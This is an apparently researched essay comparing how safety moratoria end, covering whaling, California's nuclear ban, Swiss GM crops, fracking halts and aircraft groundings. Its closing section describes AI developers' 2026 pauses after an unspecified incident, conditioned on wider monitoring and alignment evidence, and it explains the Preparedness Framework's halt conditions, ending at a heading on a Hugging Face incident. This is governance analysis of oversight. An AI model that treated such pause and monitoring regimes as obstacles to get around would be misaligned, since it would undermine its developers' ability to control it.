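Instead, members negotiated the wider scheme for 12 years. They argued about how many observers to send, how to track ships, whether to keep DNA records of every whale killed, and who should pay. In 2004 the commission's chairman proposed lifting the moratorium in stages, with whaling allowed only in national waters for perhaps the first five years. Some governments objected to any link between the scheme and an end to the moratorium, although the scheme was meant to manage commercial whaling. In 2006 the negotiators reported an impasse, and the commission planned no further work.

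The three-quarters rule explains less of the deadlock than it seems to. Morishita partly blames the rule, since neither side has enough votes to change the catch limits, but Japan's 2005 proposal to adopt a scheme and lift the moratorium would have failed under a simple majority too, with 23 votes for and 29 against. The rule may have mattered more in 2006, when supporters of whaling won a non-binding declaration, by one vote, that the moratorium was "no longer necessary". But that year was unusual, as opponents of whaling have had clear majorities in more recent votes, and in 2018 Japan failed to get the threshold lowered.

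### The arguments over whaling

Morishita, a Japanese fisheries scientist who later chaired the International Whaling Commission, argues that opponents of whaling made a temporary moratorium permanent without ever winning a vote for a permanent ban. He quotes British delegates who said in 1981 that they had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". He complains that whenever the whaling countries accepted a condition, their opponents added another. The commission itself says that some whales are abundant, including several hundred thousand Antarctic minke whales.

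The commission's history partly supports Morishita's complaint, though he is hardly neutral. In 1994 the unresolved issues were mostly surveys, inspection and catch limits. By 2004 members were also arguing about animal welfare, whale sanctuaries and Japan's hunting of whales for research.

Defenders of the moratorium can point out that whalers killed almost 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, when the commission had already been regulating catches for more than a decade. Whalers killed an estimated 2.9 million whales over the whole twentieth century. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) describes the moratorium as an action considered critical for the survival of many species. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), which campaigns against whaling, stresses that most member states support the halt and have repeatedly rejected proposals to overturn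 it.

Defenders also argue that whales now face other threats, including fishing nets, ship strikes, noise and climate change. This argument is weaker against the catch-limit procedure than against whaling in general, because the scientific committee advised in 1994 that adjusting the calculation further for environmental change would add little benefit.

The stronger reply to Morishita is that science was never the only condition. In the same 1981 statement, Britain also wanted satisfactory methods of killing, and a country that thinks whaling is cruel has no reason to change its vote just because whales are numerous. But the binding text didn't mention cruelty, so the whaling countries could reasonably feel that their opponents had changed the terms.

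The 1946 whaling treaty aimed to conserve whales so that the industry could develop in an orderly way, but the commission changed its stated aims in 2018. The Florianópolis Declaration (2018) includes restoring whale populations to "pre-industrial levels" in the commission's role and reaffirms the importance of keeping the moratorium. Members adopted it by 40 votes to 27, with four abstentions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018). That December, Japan announced that it would leave the commission, and it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in 2019.

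Norway had already returned to commercial whaling in 1993, using the objection it had lodged to the original decision. Iceland left the commission, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation and resumed whaling in 2006. These exits probably helped the moratorium survive, because the countries that most wanted to hunt whales could do so without getting it lifted, and Japan's departure removed a vote against it.

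A compromise proposed in 2010 would have brought this whaling back under the commission's control. For ten years, the whaling countries would have caught fewer whales, and in return the commission would have accepted the remaining hunts while keeping the moratorium in its rules. Members could not agree, and Japan said the main obstacle was a demand that it set an end date for its Antarctic whaling. Morishita argues that anti-whaling governments preferred a ban that looked intact to a deal that would have saved more whales. That may be unfair to governments that doubted the whaling countries would keep to the agreed numbers, though the deal's terms did call for smaller catches.

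The latest challenge was a resolution from Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling. Its supporters dropped it in October 2026, on the last day of the commission's meeting in Hobart, according to Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

The whaling halt is better seen as temporary until 2006, when members stopped working on the inspection requirement, the only condition left for lifting it. The commission had accepted the science in 1994 and kept the ban, but requiring inspections was reasonable after the Soviet fraud, and members were still negotiating. The main cause was changed values, or at least the values of a majority who had never much wanted whaling to return. The voting rule then made the outcome harder to reverse.

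### California waits for a federal solution to nuclear waste

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved technology for dealing with their waste. According to a California State Senate analysis, the law requires approved technology for both reprocessing spent fuel and disposing of high-level waste. The state's energy commission must also report the federal approvals to the legislature.

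Boeing could work towards ending the 737 MAX grounding by redesigning the plane's software, but a company that wants to build a reactor in California can do almost nothing to meet the state's condition, which depends on a national solution to nuclear waste. California officials can't meet it either. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a permanent repository in 1987, but the federal government abandoned the project around 2010 and has not picked another site.

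The law is a borderline safety halt. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983, the court accepted California's argument that the law's purpose was economic, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste could become very expensive. The state had to argue this because only the federal government may regulate radiation safety. Supporters now defend the law mainly on safety grounds. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, told Sierra Daily News that the country was "no closer to a responsible solution" for spent fuel after 50 years. High-level waste from the state's closed reactors is still stored at the reactor sites, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature.

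A bill to loosen the law failed in February 2024 (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2023), and another died in January 2026. The next month Lisa Calderon, a Democratic member of the state assembly, introduced a bill to exempt reactor designs that the federal government had licensed since 2005. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) attributed the renewed interest to the state's climate goals and the electricity demand of AI.

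An amendment turned Calderon's bill into a proposal for a study days before its first committee hearing, Davis Vanguard (2026) reported. Under the amended bill, agencies could evaluate what nuclear power might contribute, but the ban on new plants would stay, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Lifting the moratorium wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to build reactors, according to Ralph Cavanagh, an environmentalist who helped negotiate an earlier plan to close Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant (Insurance Journal, 2026). After 50 years, it's hard to know how many reactors the law has prevented and how many would have been too expensive anyway.

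California's halt is still legally temporary, as it was in 1976, but it became indefinite in practice when the federal government gave up on Yucca Mountain and left nobody working towards a specific site for nuclear waste. The waste problem is real, so the condition isn't just a pretext. But the unmet condition explains only part of why the halt has lasted, because the legislature could repeal the halt with an ordinary law. In 2022, legislators acted to save Diablo Canyon from closure but left the bar on new plants in place. In *Q&A*, von Kaenel (2026) called the moratorium "a third rail of environmental politics", meaning a subject that politicians fear to touch.

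### Switzerland has renewed its crop moratorium five times

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in November 2005. It has a fixed end date, so it lapses unless parliament votes to extend it. Parliament has done so five times:

| Extension | New end date | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| First | November 2013 | To let a national research programme finish |
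| Second | End of 2017 | Part of the farm policy for 2014–17 |
| Third | End of 2021 | To work out how modified and other crops could coexist |
| Fourth | End of 2025 | To prepare rules for newer techniques, such as gene editing |
| Fifth | End of 2030 | To gain time for a law on those techniques |

The government asked for the first extension so that researchers could complete their work "without political pressure", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"*. Their programme studied the benefits and risks of releasing genetically modified plants. In 2012 the researchers reported no particular danger to health or the environment from the genetic modification itself, though they expected little economic benefit for Swiss farmers.

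Parliament extended the moratorium again instead of letting it expire in 2013, as it could have done if the halt had depended on the research. The reasons for the halt had shifted towards what people wanted to eat and grow. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* says the government would draft rules for cultivation if consumers became more accepting and farmers showed real interest. In 2016 the government proposed grouping modified crops in particular areas, which might have satisfied both sides, but the moratorium remained in place.

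The fourth extension of Switzerland's GMO moratorium clarified and arguably widened its scope. The lower house backed the extension by 144 votes to 27 and explicitly included gene-edited plants, according to *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021) from GMWatch, a group that opposes such crops. *Gene Technology Act* reports that the final decision also required the government to propose, by mid-2024, a risk-based way to authorise new breeding techniques.

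The Swiss government was late in announcing, in September 2024, that it would draft a special law, which it planned to send to parliament in early 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years*. The committee preparing the next extension of the moratorium wanted two years. The government argued for five, and the lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. The upper house then passed the five-year extension with no votes against, according to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the Moratorium on Genetic Engineering* (2025).

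This halt stopped being temporary in the original sense with its second extension, because the research meant to inform the decision had finished. Most Swiss politicians seem to see little reason to annoy voters by allowing a crop that few farmers want, and the extension was not driven by evidence of danger. The moratorium is also fairly easy to keep because, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, it does not apply to field trials or to the sale of modified food and animal feed.

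The extensions can reasonably be defended because the expiry date has made Parliament vote on the moratorium every few years, and large majorities have supported it. The halt has therefore not survived through neglect or because a minority blocked its end, even though the expiry date has been useless for predicting when it would finish.

### New York turns a review into a ban

Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, means pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. New York put large-scale fracking on hold in 2008 while its environmental regulator studied the effects. Companies were already drilling in the same gas-rich rock in neighbouring Pennsylvania.

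The review was repeatedly delayed and grew to include a study by the state's health department. Governor Andrew Cuomo announced the resulting ban on 17 December 2014, the month after he won re-election. The acting health commissioner, Howard Zucker, had found "significant questions and risks to public health" that were still unanswered, according to The Washington Times (2014). The regulator made the ban official in June 2015, after receiving more than 260,000 public comments, and its head called the ban "the only reasonable alternative", Carrier Management (2015) reported.

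New York treated uncertainty about fracking's risks as a reason to wait in 2008 and as a reason to ban it in 2014. The formal decision still used some temporary language. As quoted in NRDC's *New York State's Fracking Ban Is Official*, it said fracking should not proceed "until the science provides sufficient information" about the risks and whether the state could manage them. But officials had no deadline for reconsidering the question.

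Evidence of danger did play a part. Scientific American's *Fracking Banned in New York* says the research suggests that fracking can be done safely but often isn't. A government could respond with either a ban or strict regulation, and science can't settle which is better. Pennsylvania had much of the same evidence and kept drilling. New York's regulator also expected other limits to reduce the number of wells substantially, so the state had less to lose from a ban.

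Cuomo's announcement turned the temporary halt into a ban, but a later governor could still have reversed it because it was a regulator's decision. In 2019, state senator Jen Metzger introduced a bill to give the ban "the permanence of law" (New York State Senate, *Senator Metzger Introduces Legislation to Codify New York's Fracking Ban*, 2019). The legislature included a permanent ban in the state budget in April 2020. It also started a new moratorium, on fracking with gelled propane instead of water (NRDC, *New York State Codifies Fracking Ban in Budget*). NRDC, an environmental group that had campaigned for the ban, said this put the state on track to ban that method too. When someone proposes a temporary halt, companies fear that it will be treated as a step towards prohibition in this way.

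### England stops, starts and stops again

In 2011, fracking near Blackpool in north-west England set off two small earthquakes, and work stopped. The government allowed fracking again in December 2012, but companies had to pause if they caused an earthquake of magnitude 0.5 or more. People on the surface would not normally feel an earthquake of magnitude 0.5.

The government had lifted an earlier moratorium on fracking under a clear condition, which the company Cuadrilla repeatedly failed to meet. Its fracking at Preston New Road, near Blackpool, caused a series of tremors, including one of magnitude 2.9 in August 2019. The government imposed a new moratorium that November and said it would not allow fracking again without compelling new evidence that companies could do it safely.

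Prime Minister Liz Truss lifted the moratorium in September 2022 without that evidence. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made gas scarce and expensive, and the government argued that it was "appropriate to pursue all means" of producing more, according to Keating's *Government moves to lift fracking ban in England*. The decision broke with the manifesto on which her party had won the last election, and it angered some of the party's members of parliament.

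Truss resigned in October, a day after a chaotic parliamentary vote on fracking, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium within days. According to the Grantham Research Institute, a climate research centre in London, his decision followed a British Geological Survey report that found fracking could cause earthquakes strong enough to damage buildings. The moratorium had been lifted for about five weeks, which was too short for any company to resume fracking.

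The present Labour government wants to make the halt on fracking permanent. In January 2026, ministers said they were "committed to ending fracking for good" (UK government, *Government revised response*, 2026). Tremors caused the halts in 2011 and 2019, but the reasons for a permanent halt are much broader. When Ed Miliband, then energy secretary, announced the plan in October 2025, he called fracking dangerous but also said it would not cut energy bills or create lasting jobs and would break climate commitments (Envirotec, 2025).

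The planned law has gaps. In June 2026 a minister confirmed that it would stop the government issuing new licences that companies could use for fracking, according to Parallel Parliament's *Fracking* (2026). The government said it planned to rely on the moratorium for companies with existing licences, according to Drill or Drop (2025). But the moratorium does not cover some fracking that uses smaller volumes of fluid. In the UK Parliament's *Fracking moratorium and onshore fossil fuel exploration* (2025), 35 members of parliament complained that such methods had also caused tremors at Preston New Road.

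England's halt is therefore still temporary in law, although the government no longer presents it that way. It would be easier to reverse than New York's. Ministers can drop a moratorium themselves, as Truss did, but they would need parliament's agreement to repeal a law. The Boar (2025) reported that Reform UK, a rival party, has promised to lift any ban "immediately" if it wins the next election.

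## What explains why some halts end quickly and others do not?

The FAA cleared the 737-9 to fly again in under three weeks, while California has barred new nuclear plants for 50 years.

| Halt | Who wrote the criteria | Who could lift it | If nobody acted | Length | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, first grounding, 1954 | Committee led by the airline | Minister, on officials' advice | Continued | 10 weeks | About 60 modifications |
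| DC-10, 1979 | FAA | FAA | Continued | 37 days | Pylon inspections |
| Space Shuttle, 1986 | Presidential commission | NASA | Continued | 32 months | Redesigned joint, fewer commercial launches |
| Space Shuttle, 2003 | Accident board | NASA | Continued | Almost 30 months | In-orbit inspections, rescue plans |
| 787, 2013 | Boeing and FAA | FAA | Continued | About 100 days | Battery enclosure |
| 737 MAX in the US, 2019 | Boeing and FAA | FAA | Continued | 20 months | New software, simulator training |
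| 737-9, 2024 | Boeing and FAA | FAA | Continued | Under 3 weeks | Production cap |
| MD-11, 2025 | Boeing and FAA | FAA | Continued | 6 months | Regular bearing checks and replacement |
| Three Mile Island 1, 1979 | Nuclear commission | Commission, subject to courts | Continued | Over 6 years | Staffing limits, closer oversight |
| US deepwater drilling, 2010 | Interior Department | Interior Secretary or courts | Expired | 4½ months, plus 4½ to the first permit | Stricter permits, new regulator |
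| Japanese reactors, 2011 | New regulator | Regulator, governors and mayors | Continued | Over 4 years for the first lasting restart; 18 reactors still shut | Stricter standards |
| German reactors, 2011 | Government | Government | Expired | 3 months, then permanent | Closure |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists, then NIH | Scientists | Continued | 7 months, or 23 to NIH's rules | NIH guidelines |
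| Bird flu research, 2012 | Researchers | Researchers | Expired | 1 year instead of 60 days | US funding criteria |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | US government | US government | Continued | 38 months | Extra review |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | FDA and CDC | FDA and CDC | Continued | 10 days | Warning, later limits on use |
| Gain-of-function, 2025 | White House | US agencies | Continued | At least 18 months | Funding ban for some work, review for more |
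| Commercial whaling, 1982 | Whaling commission | Three-quarters of votes cast | Continued | Over 40 years | Still in force |
| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | Legislature | Legislature, or federal approval of waste technology | Continued | 50 years | Still in force |
| Modified crops in Switzerland, 2005 | Voters, then parliament | Parliament | Expired | 21 years | In force until 2030 |
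| Fracking in New York, 2008 | State officials | State officials | Continued | 6 years, then permanent | Ban |
| Fracking in England, 2011 | Government | Ministers | Continued | Over a year | Tremor limit |
| Fracking in England, 2019 | Government | Ministers | Continued | 7 years, with a five-week gap | Still in force |

Work resumed after 16 of these 23 halts, 13 of them within three years. Eight halts were still in force after three years, and work has resumed after only three of those. In Japan, one of the three, it has resumed only at some reactors. Waiting may not itself make a halt harder to end, because halts that are hard to end for other reasons also last longer.

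In most of the shortest halts, a single agency decided when the halt ended. Halts usually lasted for years when a court, a governor or a large majority also had to agree to end them. Deepwater drilling is an exception, because a judge tried to end that halt early. English fracking is also an exception, because ministers could have ended the 2019 halt on their own but lifted it for only five weeks.

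It seems to matter less whether the same people write the criteria and lift the halt. After the Columbia accident, an independent board wrote the criteria, but NASA resumed flights with three of the 15 unmet.

### A fault that somebody can fix

Halts ended fastest where engineers had one fault to deal with and could test their solution. Mechanics could check a 737-9 for missing bolts, and Boeing could test a steel battery box by setting fire to the battery inside. In the vaccine pause, regulators could similarly count the clots and compare them with deaths from COVID-19, although nobody fixed the vaccine itself.

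The 737 MAX fits this explanation less well. Investigators understood the software problem fairly early, but the search for a fix uncovered seven safety issues, and the grounding lasted 20 months. The first Comet grounding lasted only ten weeks even though nobody had identified the fault, and another Comet crashed 16 days after flights resumed. Identifying a specific fault therefore makes it safer to end a halt quickly, but officials can also end one quickly by guessing at the cause.

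A halt is also more likely to end quickly if the applicant has the power to meet the criteria, as Boeing did and would-be reactor builders in California do not. Tuberculosis researchers in 2025 could only wait for the White House to finish its policy. English fracking is harder to classify, because Cuadrilla controlled how much fluid it pumped but not how the rock responded.

Three Mile Island is the main exception. Its owner replaced managers and retrained operators, but the restart still took over six years, partly because new scandals kept emerging. In contrast, Johnson & Johnson had little to do during the vaccine pause, which lasted ten days because the agencies had set themselves a short, urgent task. How quickly a halt ends seems to depend mainly on whether somebody can meet the condition and also wants the halt to end. The federal government could in principle meet California's condition,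 but it has little reason to do so for California's sake.

### Who loses money, and who wants the activity back

A company that loses money every day a halt lasts has a strong reason to do the work needed to end it. FedEx, for example, helped Boeing design the MD-11 repair. A halt can go on much longer when nobody is losing much. Few Swiss farmers want genetically modified crops, and it's unclear whether anyone would build a reactor in California if the state allowed it.

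But large losses often fail to end a halt. TEPCO waited almost 14 years to restart a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. German utilities won compensation but never reopened their plants. Losses can even remove the pressure to resume, as when UPS retired its MD-11s instead of repairing them. So concentrated losses explain who pushes to end a halt better than they explain whether it ends.

Public acceptance better explains the halts that never ended. Many opponents of whaling, fracking, genetically modified crops and German nuclear power wanted the activity to stop even if it could be made safer. Herzog and Parson distinguish three types of moratoria: those that manage a risk, those that reflect a conflict of principle, and those that serve as a bargaining tool. The adopted text of the whaling halt fits the risk-management type, but many of the governments that voted for it objected to whaling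 on principle.

Three Mile Island is again an exception. Local opposition could not stop the restart because the commission could consider only the grounds Congress had given it. Public opposition probably matters most when the people deciding whether to lift the halt answer to voters or are free to weigh any argument.

Public acceptance can easily become a circular explanation, because a long halt is often the best evidence that the public rejects the activity. Attitudes from before the halt are a fairer test. Germany's support the explanation, since the country already had a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Acceptance seems to explain whether a halt ends at all, while a workable fix and a motivated applicant seem to explain how long it takes.

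### Default rules and sunset clauses

Four of the halts had an end date, but none of them ended on that date with work restarting. The Interior Department lifted the drilling moratorium early. The German shutdown orders expired, but the reactors stayed off. Flu researchers continued their pause well past the planned 60 days, and the Swiss parliament has renewed its moratorium five times.

This is surprising because there are good reasons to expect defaults to matter. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but that this difference is large because legislatures find it so hard to act. He traces part of the case for expiry dates to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. Hamilton thought the limit would force legislators to reconsider the army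 in public and give opponents a regular chance to warn the public.

Modern practice is mixed. Congress let a ban on some assault weapons lapse after ten years, despite proposals to keep it, but renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law passed after the September 2001 attacks.

An expiry date matters less when a measure is easy to renew. National emergencies in the United States expire after a year unless the president, who can decide alone, renews them. Congress introduced this safeguard in 1976, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. By May 2023, presidents had declared 76 emergencies under the act and 41 were still active, the oldest from 1979, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Never-Ending Emergencies* (2023).

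Congress had ended only one of the 76 emergencies, the one for COVID-19, and the president agreed to it. Since 1985 Congress has needed either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. That threshold is clearly an obstacle, but it can't be the whole explanation. Congress also ended no emergencies in the law's first years, when majorities in both houses were enough, though presidents had declared few by then.

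A moratorium can end because it is hard to renew. In 1998 members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software and streamed films, and they kept renewing this moratorium at their conferences every two years, according to IISD's *Online Tariffs?*. Digital Policy Alert's *Termination of WTO Moratorium on Customs Duties on Electronic Transmissions* records that it ended on 30 March 2026 because members could not reach a consensus to extend it. This is the clearest lapse of any moratorium discussed here, although it was not a safety halt. By contrast, the Swiss moratorium is easier to renew because it needs only ordinary parliamentary majorities, which its supporters have easily found.

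The whaling halt works the other way, because ending it takes three-quarters of the votes. A threshold that high can keep a halt in place after it has lost support, but for most of its history the whaling halt has had enough support to continue without one.

Bar-Siman-Tov found that most of the temporary laws in his study of Israel's parliament had expired, although scholars tend to assume that such laws usually persist. Temporary laws had also become more common, from 3.5% of the laws passed by the first parliament to 15.4% of those passed by the nineteenth.

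Experiments give more reason for concern. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis whether interrogators should be allowed to use physical measures on Jewish terrorism suspects. When the policy was described as new, 59.2% approved. When it was described as already in force and up for extension, 74.8% did. Approval did not differ significantly between a policy in force for six months and one in force for five years, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether the policy had worked.

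Describing a new policy as temporary did not, by itself, significantly raise approval. But when another experiment offered three options, 43.8% of respondents approved the policy for a limited time, 17.5% approved it permanently and 38.7% rejected it. A temporary version can therefore win over people who want a compromise, and its existence then makes an extension more likely. The respondents were members of the public, though, and some may have assumed that an existing policy must have been useful. Legislators who hear from an industry every week could behave differently.

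Kysar (2011) recommends a presumption against temporary legislation, partly because it gives legislators more opportunities to extract benefits from interest groups and makes planning harder. The leverage can also be used legitimately, and Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes expiry dates as a bargaining tool that gives legislatures more influence over agencies. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a study of American states, concludes that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal requires an active choice. That advice seems sensible for safety halts, but Swiss legislators have made an active choice every few years and have always renewed.

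### What 23 cases cannot settle

The five explanations overlap too much to tell apart using these cases. A grounded airliner typically has an identifiable fault, an owner losing money, a single regulator, criteria the manufacturer can meet and a public that wants to fly. Whaling has almost none of these. If groundings end sooner, any of the five explanations could be the reason, and five of the groundings had the same regulator.

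Some of the explanations came from these cases, so the cases can't properly test them. The cases are also unusually prominent. By contrast, the dataset *Moratorium Nation* covers local American moratoria on new development, such as data centres, most of which last 6 to 12 months while officials study the effects and write rules.

The lengths of the halts also do not show whether officials chose well. The second Comet crash showed that a halt had ended too early, but nobody can observe an accident that a longer halt prevented.

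### When is another month worth it?

A simple formula helps with the question of when a halt should end. Suppose the halt costs *c* a month and an accident after work resumes would cost *L*. If another month of repairs and tests lowers the chance of an accident by *d*, it avoids an expected loss of *d* × *L*. The extra month is worth its cost when *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, or:

*d* > *c*/*L*

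In an invented example, a halt costs $200 million a month and an accident would cost $20 billion. The chance of an accident is 12% at the start and halves every month. Extending the halt by a month is worth the cost only if it cuts that chance by more than 1 percentage point.

| Months of halt | Chance of an accident after resuming | Reduction from the latest month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | – |
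| 1 | 6% | 6 points |
| 2 | 3% | 3 points |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| 4 | 0.75% | 0.75 points |
| 5 | 0.38% | 0.38 points |
| 6 | 0.19% | 0.19 points |
| 7 | 0.09% | 0.09 points |

The halt should end after the third month, which is the last one worth its cost. By then the halt will have cost $600 million, and the remaining risk is valued at another $300 million, for a total of $900 million.

Now suppose a company bears the whole monthly cost but would pay only $5 billion of the $20 billion if there were an accident, with the rest falling on victims, other companies and taxpayers. An extra month is worthwhile to the company only if it cuts the risk by more than 4 points, so the company wants to resume after one month. An official might expect to be blamed for the full $20 billion but feel only a tenth of the monthly cost, because the lost wages and profits are other people's. The official's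 threshold is 0.1 points, so the official wants to wait six months.

The company and the official can both choose the wrong date without being careless or dishonest. The total cost to everyone is $1.4 billion at the company's date and about $1.24 billion at the official's, compared with $900 million at three months. If the company had to pay half the cost of an accident, it would wait two months, and the official's date would then be the more expensive mistake.

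Officials sometimes prefer not to wait. The drilling moratorium hurt Interior Secretary Salazar's side politically, and the vaccine regulators could see how many people COVID-19 was killing. Officials probably lift halts sooner when the people harmed by waiting are as easy to identify as the people an accident would harm.

The formula has some important limits:

- Progress can come all at once. Five months of testing may reduce the risk only when the results arrive, so it can be better to compare the cost and benefit of the whole period than to judge each month separately.
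- A month in which nobody works on the problem may not reduce the risk at all. Waiting is then pointless, and the real choice is between resuming and giving up the activity.
- Somebody has to estimate *d*. Engineers can sometimes do this for an aircraft part, but the consultants who assessed gain-of-function research could not.
- Some objections don't concern accidents. A person who thinks whaling is cruel expects harm every time it goes to plan.

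### Do emergencies leave permanent restrictions?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in a 1987 book that American government grew in the twentieth century through a ratchet effect. It expanded suddenly in a war or depression and shrank afterwards, but not back to the size it would have reached without the crisis. Some of this growth survived as agencies and legal precedents, but Higgs put more weight on changes in belief, because people who had lived with wider government powers came to see them as normal.

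He also thought governments prefer methods that hide the cost of their policies. Conscription, for example, puts part of the cost of an army on the conscripts instead of on taxpayers. A safety halt is attractive for a similar reason, because ordering a company to stop costs the treasury little at first. Germany's government did have to pay, but only a decade after it closed the reactors.

Critics have attacked both the ratchet theory and the evidence for it. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) examine a version of the theory that concerns constitutional protections. They object that it has no mechanism that would let emergency powers grow but stop them from shrinking, and add that a ratchet, if one exists, isn't necessarily bad.

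Statistical evidence for a ratchet effect, in which government stays larger after a crisis, is mixed. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) found apparent ratchets in US spending after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression, using data since 1800. Only those of the First World War and the Depression remained clear after he allowed for war-related spending and for the way each year's spending resembles the last. In *Crises and Government*, Young and Bologna (2016) studied 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and found that financial and economic crises mostly had no significant effect on the size or scope of government. Inflation and currency crises led to less regulation over the following ten years. By contrast, in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2001) found that spending in richer countries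 rose in recessions and only partly fell back, with a long-run effect of about 2% of GDP.

In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs replied that economists had wrongly reduced his thesis to spending, when he also meant the scope and power of government. His point is fair when applied to safety halts, because a new inspection rule can matter a great deal and barely affect a budget. But it makes his thesis harder to test, since nobody has a good way to measure government power over 200 years.

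The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has better evidence about how long policies last. He collected more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided in referendums since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, and compared those that passed with those that failed. A measure that gets 49% of the vote is probably about as popular as one that gets 51%, so later differences between the two groups should come mostly from the result itself.

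A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies that eventually passed did so within the first few decades, and the gap then stayed fairly stable. Some of this catching up comes from supporters trying again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that places where a land conservation measure narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more such referendums.

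Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence mainly to fading attention. He found no evidence that policies changed people's minds or built up their own support, which is hard to reconcile with Higgs's emphasis on beliefs. Inattention could be the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule could not find, but it isn't really a ratchet, because it preserves narrow defeats as well as narrow victories. A halt that narrowly fails to pass may therefore also stay unenacted for decades.

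His study covers ordinary laws, most of which nobody promised to lift, so the 80% figure doesn't predict how long a safety halt will last. But the study suggests another reason why concentrated losses matter. Policies that affected more people directly, or got more news coverage before the vote, were less likely to last. Airlines with grounded planes keep a halt on the agenda, while few people have had a regular reason to think about California's law since 1976. The whaling halt is an exception, since governments have argued about it for four decades without ending it.

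### Growing halts and lasting oversight

Restrictions can outlive the original emergency in two ways. The halt can grow, as in New York, where officials turned a review into a ban. It can also end but leave new oversight behind, as when deepwater drillers resumed work under stricter permit requirements.

Lasting oversight is much more common in these cases. All 16 halts that ended with work resuming led to some lasting change, though for the Comet and the 787 the change was mostly to the aircraft. Six halts grew. Germany and New York made theirs permanent, and the whaling and Swiss crop halts continued long after the scientific work meant to inform the decision to end them. The 2025 gain-of-function pause is partly becoming a ban, and the British government wants to turn England's fracking halt into a ban too. California's halt has lasted longer than any of these without growing.

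New oversight is also easier to reverse than a growing halt. NIH exempted most recombinant DNA experiments within a few years, and Japan's parliament loosened its limit on the age of reactors. Oversight sometimes tightens, as it did for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. But once an activity resumes, regulators can see which rules are useful. The FAA could not have compared its own inspections of new 737 MAXs with Boeing's while the planes were grounded.

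## How have AI companies ended their own pauses?

When AI companies pause their own work, they usually write the conditions for resuming and decide when they have met them. OpenAI did this several times in 2026.

| Halt | What stopped | Condition for resuming | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools | New security controls for each job | In stages |
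| After the July incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Safer research environments, wider monitoring | After two weeks |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | Meeting those controls | In stages |
| Announced 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Working safeguards, more evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
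| Announced 25 September | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Working fixes, more adversarial testing | Restarted on 1 October |
| Reported 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's alignment standards | A newer model came out in November |

### What companies promised about stopping

Many leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards a model with those abilities would need. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three early frameworks and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards were inadequate.

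AI companies' safety frameworks generally say less about restarting work than about pausing it. They imply that work can continue once the required safeguards are in place, but leave open how good those safeguards have to be and who checks them.

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. A model reaches its highest risk level, Critical, in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. The April 2025 version committed OpenAI to halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified the safeguards such a model would need. An internal group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them.

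This gives OpenAI someone with the authority to lift a pause and a rough procedure for doing so, but everyone involved works for the company or sits on its board. The 2025 version also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the change would not add much to overall risk.

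OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for models covered by the European Union's AI Act, describes the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach, which sometimes goes beyond current law. OpenAI can change the rules that go beyond the law on its own.

### The halts after the Hugging Face incident

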